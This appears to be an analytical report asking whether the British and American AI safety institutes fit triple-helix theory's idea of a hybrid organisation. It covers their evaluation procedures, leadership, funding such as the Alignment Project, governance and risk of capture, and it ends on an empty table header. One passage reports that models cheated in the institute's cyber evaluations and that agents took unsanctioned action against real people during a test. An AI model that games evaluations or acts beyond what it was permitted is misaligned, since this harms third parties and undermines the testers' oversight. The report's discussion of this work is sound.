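# AI safety institutes as triple-helix hybrid organisations: fit, stability and capture

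## What do AI safety institutes do?

AI safety institutes are government-funded technical bodies that test advanced AI models and research their risks. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, around the time of an AI safety summit that the British government hosted at Bletchley Park. Japan, Singapore and the European Union followed in early 2024, and Canada and South Korea soon planned their own, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS.

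The institutes deal mostly with developers, the few companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A developer trains a model, tests it in-house and then releases it. Before the release, outsiders can examine the model only with the developer's permission, which is called pre-deployment access. The British and American institutes get this access through voluntary agreements.

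AI safety institutes mainly run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. The testers look mostly for dangerous abilities, such as helping an amateur make a chemical or biological weapon, breaking into a computer network, or carrying out long tasks alone in ways that people would struggle to control. Companies and a few non-profit groups began such testing in late 2022 and early 2023, before any institute existed. Governments gave the work official standing, and a state body can also design tests using its intelligence agencies' secret knowledge of real threats.

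### From the arrival of a model to the report

In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* had described the British staff's general procedure only weeks before, which makes this test a convenient case to follow.

The staff first have to choose a model to test. The British team chose systems likely to match or beat the best then available. They judged this partly by the computing power used in training, since more of it tends to produce a more capable model, but admitted that this method could miss other risky systems. OpenAI gave the US and UK institutes access to o1 for a limited period before its release. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) say they tested "a version of" o1, so it may have differed from the one customers later used.

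Before writing questions, testers need a risk model, which describes how a given ability would lead to actual harm and in whose hands. If the worry is an inexperienced criminal, the prompts should read like an inexperienced person's, and the British team suggested copying them from recorded sessions with such users. Some abilities are too dangerous to test directly, so testers use a harmless substitute task and must check with specialists that it is a fair proxy. For o1, the two institutes chose three areas: biology, cyber attack, and software and AI development.

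The cheapest tests are fixed sets of questions. A program gives the questions to the model, and a second language model marks the answers using a scheme written by experts. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a recent example, DualChem, which Scale AI developed with the US institute. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested roughly 30 models, which were right about half the time, and the best scored about 67%. When the models identified a question as potentially harmful, they still answered it in most cases.

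Other methods come closer to real use. In an agent evaluation, the model uses software tools to work through a task with many steps. Often the testers hide a "flag" in a target computer system, as in a hacking contest, and the model succeeds if it finds the flag. In red-teaming, human experts probe the model themselves, sometimes following a set scenario and sometimes pursuing a loose goal such as making a lot of money. An uplift study compares people who have the model with people who have only ordinary tools like internet search. Of these methods, it probably comes closest to measuring how much more harm someone could do with the model than without it, which is what a minister would want to know. But uplift studies are slow, and the British team thought it impractical to run one for every risk.

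Because time before a release is short, the team proposed to use slower methods only when faster ones gave cause for further testing. Automated tests would come first, taking a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. A worrying or surprising result would trigger one to two weeks of more manual work, and a serious one would lead to full expert red-teaming and perhaps an uplift study, which can last several weeks. The scheme was a pilot in October 2024, and staff called it an ideal they had not yet reached. If the automated tests miss a dangerous ability, nobody orders the slower tests, a problem the team listed as an open question.

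A low score may mean that the model is weak or that the testers failed to draw out what it can do. Testers therefore try different prompts, train the model a little further on the subject, give it extra software and try to break its safeguards, which researchers call elicitation. Elicitation can also make scores misleadingly high if the testers tune the model on the tasks they later use for scoring, so they keep the two sets of tasks separate. Finally, they compare the result with a baseline, which is the performance of either humans or other leading models.

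In the o1 case, each institute ran its own tests, and the two worked together on method and interpretation. According to NIST, the US standards agency that houses the American institute, the institutes gave OpenAI their findings before it released the model on 5 December 2024. OpenAI confirmed the tests in its system card, the safety document for o1, but left out the results. The institutes published their account on 18 December.

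That public account covers only part of what an evaluation produces. Findings also go to national security bodies and other governments, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. The trade association techUK (2024) explained that the British institute would publish selected results but keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation. A good result does not certify that a model is safe. The British team thought the science was too young for anyone to do that, and techUK described the results as early warning signs. CSIS hoped that the institutes might come to resemble the American agency that crash-tests cars and gives them star ratings, so that a developer could advertise a pass. The analogy seems premature to me because crash-test ratings rely on a settled test, which model evaluators still lack.

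 Put more plainly, crash-testers have a settled method, and evaluators of AI models do not yet have one.

The institutes continue testing models after release, and some of this testing needs no permission. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and NIST's list of the US institute's work includes assessments of several Chinese ones, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. In April 2026 the British institute published a study of the hacking skills of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The model was the second to complete a simulated attack on a company network from start to finish, but The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* pointed out that the network had no active defences, so the result tells us little about well-defended targets. The first, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, was not on general release, whereas GPT-5.5 already was, as the programmer and blogger Willison (2026)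 noted at the time.

More capable models have also made the tests harder to run. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* records several difficulties from 2026. Staff found cheating in all of their cyber capability evaluations, and a model's measured ability changed when they let it use more computing power. In one routine cyber test, AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, and the institute then changed the security of its test systems.

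### Common features and functions

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) compared the British, American and Japanese institutes and found the same basic design. All three were part of government and had technical specialists at their core. Each had a mandate for the safety of advanced AI but was not in charge of AI policy as a whole. They had no regulatory powers, so they could neither order a developer to hand over a model nor forbid its release.

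Araujo and colleagues thought this last feature had advantages, since it spared the institutes some bureaucracy and political conflict. It also raises the question of why a developer would cooperate. They answer partly that the institutes belong to governments, and a company that refuses a voluntary test risks stricter rules later. If so, some of the institutes' influence comes from powers that other parts of the state hold.

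The same authors sort the work into research, standards and cooperation, and evaluations contribute to all three. The balance differs by country. The British institute does the most research of its own. Besides testing models, it studies how to keep them under human control, funds outside researchers and gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations. Japan's institute planned to do no research and development itself and to use others' findings instead.

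The American institute tends to focus on standards, meaning voluntary guidance on how to test and secure AI systems. In late 2026 it was seeking public comment on a draft about measuring uplift. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its current remit also includes comparing American systems with adversaries' systems and opposing foreign governments' "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. Staff at Britain's AI Security Institute describe a different purpose, which is to inform governments "so they can keep the public safe".

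The EU AI Office does much of the same technical work, but it also enforces the EU's AI Act. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 comparison by the Centre for Future Generations, found that it was the only such body with regulatory powers and argued that it was not really a safety institute. One concern was that a regulator may find it harder to win the trust of the companies it tests.

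| Body | Founding date | Host body | Legal powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | November 2023 | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | No regulatory powers |
| US institute | November 2023 (announced) | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | No regulatory powers |
| Japan AISI | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | No regulatory powers |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | May 2024 (new role for an existing centre) | Infocomm Media Development Authority | No regulatory powers |
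| EU AI Office | First half of 2024 | European Commission | Enforces the AI Act |

### Names and network

Two of these bodies have changed their names more than once. The British one began in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce. It became the Frontier AI Taskforce that September, the AI Safety Institute in November and the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The initials AISI fit both institute names.

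The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It stayed within NIST, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). President Trump had signed an order on 29 September to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and the press was using the institute's new name by 12 October. NIST is still the formal host, although Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the Commerce Secretary had invited two White House officials to co-manage the institute.

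The institutes also have an international network, which governments agreed to form at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and which first met in San Francisco that November. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its members compare methods, and by July 2026 they had completed their first joint guidance for outside evaluators. The guidance covers how to choose tests, elicitation and how to make results comparable, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions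 in AI measurement* (2026).

### Between ministers and developers

An AI safety institute is part of the state but works with companies and academic researchers. Triple-helix theory, from innovation studies, concerns organisations that form between three institutional spheres: university, industry and government. Capture occurs when one group's influence lastingly diverts a public body from its public purpose to that group's interests.

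In 2024, Araujo and colleagues thought that placing the institutes inside government had probably lowered the risk of capture, compared with a body run by industry, but that closeness to developers might still affect their impartiality. Ministers also have influence over the institutes through budgets, mandates and appointments. An institute that depends on developers for access to models and on ministers for its existence could favour either, and outsiders might be slow to notice because they see only the results it is able to publish.

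## What is a hybrid organisation in triple-helix theory?

Triple-helix theory grew out of the American sociologist Henry Etzkowitz's study of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In the early 1980s he was writing about what he called the entrepreneurial university, which helps to found companies and develop its region as well as teaching and doing research, and MIT was his main example. He noticed in the letters of Karl Compton, who led MIT in the 1930s, that the university's dealings with companies often involved government too. *Theorizing the Triple Helix model* (Cai and Etzkowitz, 2020) traces the theory back to these letters.

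In the 1920s New England was losing its old industries to regions with cheaper labour and raw materials, so the governors of its six states set up the New England Council, where business, academic and political leaders discussed what to do. They first tried to attract branch plants and revive dying industries, and then turned to the region's universities. Compton proposed building new companies on academic research. These discussions also led to the venture capital firm, which buys shares in young, risky companies. According to Ranga and Etzkowitz's *Triple Helix Systems*, the council's members started from the family investment firm, added professional staff, and lobbied to change laws that kept large financial institutions out of risky ventures. Probably no one sphere could have done all of this alone.

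The name "triple helix" came later, in 1994, when Loet Leydesdorff, who studied science and technology at the University of Amsterdam, asked Etzkowitz to suggest a topic for a workshop. Etzkowitz proposed relations between university, industry and government, and called them a triple helix after the double helix of DNA. They published a joint paper in 1995 and held the workshop in January 1996. Their workshop report, *Emergence of a Triple Helix of University-Industry-Government Relations*, already gave incubators, which house and advise new companies, as an example of a hybrid organisation.

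Earlier models of innovation gave the leading role to companies or the state. Etzkowitz and Leydesdorff gave the university a larger role, and they thought it important to have three parties rather than two. In *The Triple Helix*, Etzkowitz (2008) took the argument for three from the sociologist Georg Simmel. Two parties can get stuck because they agree too much or quarrel until they separate, and a third can mediate. But Simmel's third party may also profit from the rivalry between the other two, as Cai and Etzkowitz acknowledge.

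### The three configurations

In an article of 2000, Etzkowitz and Leydesdorff distinguished three ways of arranging the spheres, which Etzkowitz later called statist, laissez-faire and balanced.

In a statist arrangement, government directs both the universities and the companies. The Soviet Union is the usual example. A Soviet research institute could not formally pass a useful result to a factory until the central planning agency approved the transfer, and waiting for the decision often blocked it. Etzkowitz and Leydesdorff thought the model had largely failed because it left too little room for ideas from below. In his book, though, Etzkowitz grants that it can produce great results with good leadership, a clear goal and a lot of money, as in the Manhattan Project.

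In a laissez-faire arrangement, the spheres are separate. Universities do basic research and supply graduates, companies compete in the market, and government only regulates and provides what the market fails to provide. Universities and companies preferably deal with each other through an intermediary. Americans tend to see their country this way, although Etzkowitz points out that its military economy is statist.

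In a balanced arrangement, the spheres overlap, and hybrid organisations form in the overlaps. Government encourages this with money or changes in the law but does not control it. Ranga and Etzkowitz consider the balanced arrangement the best setting for innovation, and in 2000 Etzkowitz and Leydesdorff wrote that most countries were trying to reach some version of it. Yet Cai and Etzkowitz admit that a purely balanced case hardly exists. They note that even Silicon Valley has a very successful private sector but a public sector too weak to keep up the education system that companies rely on for staff. Balance therefore seems to be a matter of degree, and an organisation can be a hybrid even if one sphere is much stronger than the others.

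### Taking the role of the other

Spheres come to overlap partly because organisations in one start doing another's work, which Etzkowitz calls taking the role of the other. A university takes on industry's role when it helps found companies, and a government does so when it provides venture capital. Companies take on the university's role when they do research or train people to a high level. Ranga and Etzkowitz add that this often fills a gap. For example, a university or a company may lead in a region that has no government able to do so.

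Each sphere still keeps its main role. Etzkowitz describes a sphere as having a core, which stays much the same, and a surrounding field where it can mix with the others. Universities have kept technology transfer in the core because it extends their research and teaching, but they put their endowments into separate bodies that follow financial principles. Companies' university-like units may shrink or disappear in a downturn because they are far from a company's main purpose. Mixing can also go too far, as when a start-up with academic founders gets so absorbed in research that it never reaches the market.

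An organisation does not become a hybrid just by taking on another sphere's role. A ministry that invests in start-ups is doing a financier's work, but its staff, money and orders may all still come from government. If taking on one such role were enough, many ordinary public bodies would qualify.

Much of the mixing between spheres comes from people who move between them. Some move permanently, some alternate, and others hold posts in two spheres at once. Carl Djerassi was research director of the drug company Syntex while also a chemistry professor at Stanford. William Perry left business and a half-time professorship to become US secretary of defense, then returned to the university. In the 1950s the sociologist C. Wright Mills attacked such moves because he thought they led to corporate dominance of government.

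Etzkowitz accepts that holding a second post can bias someone's judgement, but he prefers the term "confluence of interest" because the same person also carries ideas between the two organisations. As safeguards, he proposes that people declare both affiliations and stay out of decisions where the two compete. He warns against applying these safeguards too strictly, because biotechnology journals would run short of reviewers if they excluded everyone with commercial ties. Leydesdorff and Etzkowitz had sounded more worried in their workshop report, which called the system "vulnerable to corruption".

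### The three spaces

Ranga and Etzkowitz sort the spheres' joint activities into a knowledge space, a consensus space and an innovation space. Each space is a set of activities and need not be a physical place.

The knowledge space covers producing, spreading and using knowledge. For instance, after an earthquake in the mid-1980s, Mexico moved some government laboratories out of the capital, partly for safety and partly to give other regions research of their own. In the consensus space, people from the different spheres meet, argue over proposals and try to agree on a plan, as they did in the New England Council. New companies and new kinds of organisation form in the innovation space, where Ranga and Etzkowitz place most of the work of hybrids.

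The spaces can develop in any order. New England began with a council, drew on the knowledge at MIT and Harvard, and ended with the venture capital firm. Silicon Valley already had plenty of research and companies by the mid-1990s, but many of the companies had lost their academic ties or never had any. In a downturn, they felt the need to reconnect with universities and local government. A new body, Joint Venture Silicon Valley, held open meetings to look for promising technologies, and computer networking was one of the ideas it kept. Ranga and Etzkowitz think that a region with a knowledge space but no consensus space will probably waste much of its knowledge, because nobody brings together the people who could set up the necessary organisations.

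### From the transfer office to the incubator

A university technology transfer office is a standard example of a hybrid. Its staff look for research results with commercial uses, patent them, and license the patents to companies or help the researchers found a company. Before American universities did this themselves, many relied on the Research Corporation, an independent non-profit that found patentable work in universities and arranged its transfer to interested firms. Etzkowitz treats it as a product of laissez-faire thinking, because it let universities and companies do business without dealing with each other directly. The Research Corporation was an intermediary, which connected the two spheres and carried knowledge between them. An intermediary is also a hybrid only if it combines the spheres it connects.

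Leydesdorff and Etzkowitz's workshop report describes transfer officers, venture capitalists and science journalists as translators who have often worked in several spheres. They can explain a scientific finding in terms that an investor understands. One transfer officer told Etzkowitz, "Each year I have 3,000 potential new inventors", meaning the students who enter the university each year.

The university normally houses the office and pays for it, at least at first. Government contributes indirectly by funding much of the research and setting the rules. In the United States, the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 allowed universities to own inventions they made with federal money. The university hopes for income and new research questions, companies get technology without paying for all the research behind it, and government hopes for economic growth.

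The size of the gains is less certain. In *The Transformation Of University-industry-government Relations*, Leydesdorff and Etzkowitz (2001) acknowledged that industry uses only a small fraction of university innovations. Some economists objected that patents put a price on knowledge that might otherwise have reached companies freely. Leydesdorff and Etzkowitz replied by asking whether companies would find and develop that knowledge without people employed to help them. That is a reasonable question, but it leaves open whether the help is worth its cost.

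A transfer office belongs to one university but often needs partners to do much. Leuven R&D, the transfer office of the Catholic University of Leuven in Belgium, became the centre of a regional network of incubators, science parks, investors and spin-off companies. Incubators show more clearly how the spheres combine. Leydesdorff and Etzkowitz thought incubators work best as a joint venture of one or more universities, a local authority and a group of financial institutions.

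Etzkowitz describes how incubators in Brazil began in the universities, where opponents accused their founders of privatising the university. One early incubator occupied temporary quarters until a municipal government paid for a building, and it was then accepted as an official unit. Industry associations and state governments joined later, to improve the technology of existing firms as well as to start new ones, while municipalities set up their own incubators to create jobs. Etzkowitz also sees incubators as a new form of teaching for the universities, because they train groups of people to act as organisations. One non-governmental organisation worked with a university incubator to help people from the favelas, Brazil's poor urban districts, run cooperatives. The criticism died down after projects like this.

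The incubator at the University at Albany in New York State is a better example of a mixture of people than the Brazilian case, which is more about money and motives than staff. The incubator brought together academic research groups, government laboratories and companies to develop scientific instruments they could share.

Champenois and Etzkowitz (2018), in *From boundary line to boundary space*, compared three cases to find out how hybrids form. In their account, somebody recognises a gap, representatives of the three spheres meet and reach agreement, and they then design a solution to suit the circumstances. Champenois and Etzkowitz also stress the role of one individual who can work across the boundaries. Three cases are few, but the Brazilian history suggests that the steps need not come in this order, since the universities there had an incubator running before most of the other parties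 joined.

### Does the theory exclude anything?

Critics have long complained that the theory applies too broadly. Benneworth, Smith and Bagchi-Sen (2015, quoted in Cai and Etzkowitz) argued that if a concept applies to every situation, it is very hard to know how to apply it differently to different ones. Shinn (2002) used the phrase "Prepackaged Thinking" in the subtitle of *The Triple Helix and New Production of Knowledge*, a comment on the triple helix and a related school of thought. Sceptics also say that the theory is presented as neutral analysis but recommends a policy.

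It is not obvious what observation would count against triple-helix theory. Its literature treats Soviet planning, American free enterprise and Swedish science parks as configurations of the triple helix, so it is hard to think of a modern country without one. Conflict does not count as evidence against the theory either. Etzkowitz and Leydesdorff wrote that the tensions between spheres need not be resolved, and Etzkowitz takes conflicts of interest as a possible sign of creativity. Both also expect the arrangement to keep changing.

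Some researchers have added a fourth helix to the model, which in different studies is consumers, users, non-governmental organisations or the local community, and then a fifth for the natural environment. *Have Quadruple and Quintuple Helices Emerged?* argues that going from two parties to three makes a real difference, but that any larger number breaks down into sets of three. Etzkowitz and Zhou suggested keeping the original triangle and adding a second one beside it, made up of university, public and government. In both cases, the public remains outside the main three-party model.

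The theory's defenders have answered the charge of looseness in several ways. Cai and Etzkowitz say that a triple helix needs a convener whom all the parties respect and a body of knowledge with commercial potential. They cite an attempt in New York in the 1990s that petered out after the first convener handed the task to an organisation without enough standing. This account allows for failure and gives a reason for it, but they found the reason afterwards, and they acknowledge that the model came mainly from generalising about regions that had succeeded. They also describe efforts to strengthen the model with outside ideas such as institutional logics, the goals and norms by which each sphere judges good work.

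In the abstract of *The Triple Helix, Quadruple Helix, …, and an N-tuple of Helices*, Leydesdorff proposes to measure how far innovation in a place has become systemic instead of assuming that a system exists. Leydesdorff (2017), with Etzkowitz among his co-authors, reports that researchers have used such a measure, which concerns the reduction of uncertainty, to compare regions and sectors. If the measure is sound, it will show that some places lack a working triple helix, which would answer the critics. But we cannot use a figure for a whole region or sector to determine whether one organisation within it is a hybrid.

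Cai and Amaral (2022), in *Triple Helix Model of Innovation*, make a more modest claim, calling the triple helix in essence "an analogy or metaphor". This makes its looseness easier to excuse, but a serious drawback is that a metaphor can't be refuted.

The critics of triple-helix theory as a whole seem to me more persuasive than its defenders. The idea of a hybrid organisation withstands criticism better, because Ranga and Etzkowitz define it and contrast it with something else.

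### A test with five criteria

In the broad sense, a hybrid organisation combines the people, resources, functions or norms of more than one sphere. Ranga and Etzkowitz use a stricter definition, in which a "multi-sphere" institution works where all three spheres meet and combines elements of each in its design. A "single-sphere" institution, such as an ordinary government agency, operates within one sphere, with firm boundaries and little contact with the others.

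The founders' list of examples is broader than their definition. It includes angel networks, which are groups of wealthy people who invest in start-ups, and many of these seem to have no element of a university or a government. The definition also doesn't specify what counts as an element. The test below fills that gap using the cases and arguments in the founders' texts. They explicitly state only the criterion about borrowed functions, and the other four are inferences.

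| Criterion | Basis in the texts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| People from all three spheres | Inferred from the demand for elements of each sphere | Academics, government laboratories and companies at Albany |
| Resources from more than one sphere | Inferred from the cases | A Brazilian university's incubator in a building that a municipality paid for |
| Shared governance | Inferred from the balanced configuration | The board of the science park in Recife, Brazil, which represents the main local parties |
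| Functions borrowed from another sphere | Stated as the theory's core mechanism | A university that helps to found companies |
| A joint product that each sphere wants | Inferred from the parties' motives | New companies, which offer teaching, technology and jobs |

The criterion about people has some further support in Etzkowitz's lecture slides, also titled *The Triple Helix*, where he looks forward to "hybrid centers" with researchers from universities, industry and government. Requiring everyone to hold posts in two spheres at once would be too strict, so former employees of a sphere should count if they bring its skills and contacts with them. The criterion about a joint product rests on a remark by Etzkowitz and Leydesdorff that the expectation of profit drives the parties together, where "profit" may mean something different to each. The parties can therefore value the same product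 for different reasons.

The shared governance criterion has the weakest basis. Etzkowitz and Leydesdorff say that government encourages balanced arrangements without controlling them, and Ranga and Etzkowitz expect hybrids to have flatter hierarchies and less centralised decisions. Neither statement quite means that all three spheres must have a vote. The website R&D Today reports that researchers who compared several triple-helix spaces thought the ideal one would be highly autonomous, for example as a separate legal entity. Autonomy is different from shared control, but both prevent a single sphere from giving the orders. I keep the criterion for that reason, and because without it a department that takes outside money and hires widely would look the same as a joint venture.

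An organisation that meets all five criteria is clearly a hybrid, while one that only borrows a function still belongs to a single sphere. Many real cases fall in between, and for these, naming the criteria an organisation fails is more informative than counting them. A university transfer office does well on borrowed functions and a joint product but usually fails on shared governance, because the university is in charge. Since the theory's founders treat the transfer office as a standard hybrid, an organisation that fails only on shared governance should still count as a partial hybrid.

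A harder case is DARPA, the research agency the US government created after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957. Cai and Etzkowitz describe it as a government agency whose job was to organise triple-helix innovation. They think it had more freedom to decide what technology the country would need in the long run because its leadership included academics and it didn't answer directly to a minister. But its money came from the state, so it fails the criterion about resources. Any claim that it was a hybrid has to rest on who ran it, how freely they could act, and whether universities and companies wanted what it produced.

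## Do AI safety institutes fit that definition?

Like DARPA, UK AISI and the US institute are publicly funded and have recruited many of their leaders from outside government. But DARPA pays companies and universities to develop new technology, whereas AI safety institutes ask developers to share models they have already built. This makes the criterion about resources harder to apply than it looks.

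### Where the people came from

UK AISI has people from all three spheres. According to the AI Security Institute, its chair, Ian Hogarth, is a technology investor, and its director, Henry de Zoete, has been an investor and the prime minister's adviser on AI. The vice-chair, Jade Leung, has led a team at OpenAI and advised the prime minister. One research director, Pawan Mudigonda, came from Google DeepMind. The other, Chris Summerfield, also leads a laboratory at the University of Oxford. Etzkowitz thinks this kind of double post helps ideas move between spheres.

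Below its leadership, the institute has more than 100 technical staff from companies, universities and non-profit laboratories. Its policy and operations staff include people from the prime minister's office and the national security community. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with bringing technical talent into government even though it pays less than the private sector.

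The American institute had a similar mix in 2024, as the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* shows. Paul Christiano, the head of AI safety, had run a research team at OpenAI and founded a non-profit. Adam Russell directed an AI division at the University of Southern California, and Rob Reich took leave from a professorship at Stanford. Other leaders came from the White House and the Commerce Department.

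In April 2026 the US government hired a director for the institute and fired him within days, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. His successor, Chris Fall, had been an Energy Department official and later spent nearly four years at MITRE, a non-profit that does technical research for the government, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*. Fall resigned in July, and Arvind Raman, the new director of NIST, then also became acting head of the institute. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Raman was a former dean of engineering at Purdue University. Neither Fall nor Raman came from an AI developer.

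Size probably explains some of the contrast with Britain. Edaily's *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 ‘6명’* (2026), a South Korean newspaper article, reported 200 evaluation staff in Britain and 34 in the United States. In a group of 34, a few departures can remove most of the people with experience of one sphere.

### Public money and borrowed models

The state pays for both institutes. The British one has £66 million a year and priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, while the American one has $10 million a year. If the resource criterion covered only running costs, both would fail it.

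The companies' main contribution is access to their models. It seems fair to count this as a resource from industry, even though the models are what is being tested, because nobody can buy an unreleased model the way a crash-test agency can buy a car from a dealer. Developers also give UK AISI's staff some insight into how they build their systems, which goes beyond handing over a product. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that access depends on the companies' goodwill, which makes it an insecure resource.

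Companies have also put money into the Alignment Project, which UK AISI leads. Alignment research looks for ways to make AI systems do what people intend and stay under human control. The project began in July 2025 with just over £15 million. New backers added £12 million in February 2026, bringing the total to £27 million, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

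The institute names all the backers but publishes the amount only for OpenAI. CIFAR, a partner and Canadian research organisation that funds scientists at many universities, announced figures for its own contribution and that of the cloud-computing company Amazon Web Services (AWS). Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported that Anthropic and AWS would both supply computing.

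| Backer | Joined by | Published contribution |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | February 2026 | £5.6 million |
| AWS | July 2025 | Up to £5 million in cloud-computing credits |
| Anthropic | July 2025 | Computing, no amount given |
| Microsoft | February 2026 | No amount given |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute, through CIFAR | July 2025 | Up to $1 million, for Canadian research |
| Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, Safe AI Fund | July 2025 | No amounts given |
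| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures, Renaissance Philanthropy | February 2026 | No amounts given |
| UK Research and Innovation, Advanced Research and Invention Agency (both British public funders) | July 2025 | No amounts given |
| Australia's AI Safety Institute | February 2026 | No amount given |

OpenAI thus supplied about a fifth of the £27 million and nearly half of the money added in February. Readers can't work out the total private share from these figures, or tell whether the £27 million includes the AWS credits. This is a surprising gap for a public body that tests three of the four companies in the table and whose impartiality matters so much, especially as publishing the amounts would take little effort.

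The Alignment Project gives outside researchers grants of £50,000 to £1 million and does not pay for the institute's own evaluations. Its coalition of funders also offered private investment for commercial work on alignment, which recalls Etzkowitz's example of governments acting as venture capitalists. As a fund, the project meets the resources criterion better than the institute that runs it.

But it may not last. In February the UK government promised a second round of grants for the summer (*OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*). The AI Security Institute later announced on the project's website, *The Alignment Project*, that applications were closed and a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants.

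The same companies may provide a much larger sum. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (October 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic would provide up to £200 million in resources for a new British biosecurity laboratory. If UK AISI came to run or share that laboratory, companies would supply far more of its resources than they have through the Alignment Project.

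### The American consortium

The US institute instead involved outsiders through a consortium that NIST set up to support it. Organisations had 75 days, from November 2023 to January 2024, to apply. More than 600 did, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC)*, and membership grew from about 200 in February 2024 to more than 280.

The first list of members (NIST, 2024) includes the main developers, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. It also includes BP, the New York Public Library and a technology institute of the trade union federation AFL-CIO. More than 30 universities and colleges joined, including the University at Albany, whose incubator was one of the founders' examples of a hybrid.

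Each member signed a cooperative research and development agreement, a contract that American government laboratories commonly use for joint research with outsiders, and promised expertise, data, models or other help rather than money for a common fund. Members were to develop guidelines and tests together, and NIST promised that the work would be "open and transparent". They first met in person in December 2024, at the University of Maryland.

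In May 2026 NIST renamed the consortium the NIST AI Consortium, dropping the word "safety", and invited new members. The consortium's aims now include the adoption of AI and the promotion of American systems. NIST also announced six task groups. One will join the intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, in studying problems such as misinformation and leaks of sensitive information from language models. Another restarts the consortium's earlier work on chemical and biological security.

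Activity seems to have lapsed before this, because in July 2026 NIST told members in its *AI Consortium FAQs* to expect work to "resume in earnest" in August. Existing members had to sign an amended contract that limits their public statements about the consortium to one prescribed paragraph. Anyone planning an opinion article has to send NIST the draft for clearance. NIST may mainly want to stop companies from advertising an official endorsement, because the prescribed paragraph also includes a statement that NIST does not evaluate or endorse their products. Still, an agency sets terms like these for its contractors, and equal partners would be unlikely to accept them.

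By October NIST was recruiting members to help develop a measurement science for "super intelligence". NIST still asks them for expertise, models and data, and for help with infrastructure and meeting space, all of which are resources from other spheres. But the consortium is now named after NIST, and the May 2026 announcement gave the US institute no particular role in it, so the consortium is weaker evidence about the institute than it was in 2024.

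### Who is in charge?

Neither institute shares control with companies or universities. UK AISI describes itself as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Hogarth and Leung bring outside experience to its leadership, but no company or university appoints them. A developer can block one kind of work by refusing access to a model, but it cannot set the institute's budget or choose its director.

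The Alignment Project comes somewhat closer to shared governance. The AI Security Institute expects the project's advisers to "guide the direction and research focus" of the project. They include five university professors, the head of the non-profit Redwood Research and a visiting scientist at Google DeepMind. Transformer noted that one of the professors, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, also sits on OpenAI's board. But the advisers' role is only advisory, and reviewers and a separate board assessed the full applications.

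In the United States, NIST chooses the consortium's members and can change its activities to suit the government's priorities. The institute's reporting lines have shifted within government. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its leaders had been asked to report informally to a White House office. This may affect the institute's independence, but it gives universities and companies no formal share of control.

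### Borrowed work and its customers

Both institutes do work that companies or universities would otherwise do. UK AISI tests models before release, as developers do in-house, and its staff publish research, including a study in *Science* of how AI systems persuade people. It also gives grants to academics and mentors them during their projects, which is part of a senior professor's job.

The US institute also tests models and does research with companies. It has become less like a university department because it stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. By August 2026, members of Congress were asking why it had stopped. Its remaining research still counts as a borrowed function, but that criterion is the easiest to meet.

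It is less clear whether all three spheres want the product. Governments want to know what the models can do. Developers get an outside check on their safeguards. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that UK AISI's pre-release tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities. OpenAI's vice president of research, Mia Glaese, said the Alignment Project complements the company's own work. Academics also want what UK AISI offers, since researchers at 466 institutions in 42 countries submitted more than 800 applications to the Alignment Project. Many presumably mainly wanted a grant, but Brazilian municipalities also had mixed motives for backing incubators.

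The confidential evaluations fit the definition less well, because a university gains little from results its researchers cannot read. In Britain, published studies and free software partly make up for this.

American universities have less to gain. In March 2026, NIST (2026) listed the US institute's focus areas as the spread of AI through the economy, the international adoption of American AI, competition with China, secure deployment and protection from adversaries. NIST also calls the institute industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and joint research. Companies evidently value it, since OpenAI has asked policymakers to give it more money and support. Academic researchers could use the institute's methods, but little in NIST's list is meant for them.

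| Criterion | UK AISI | US institute |
|---|---|---|
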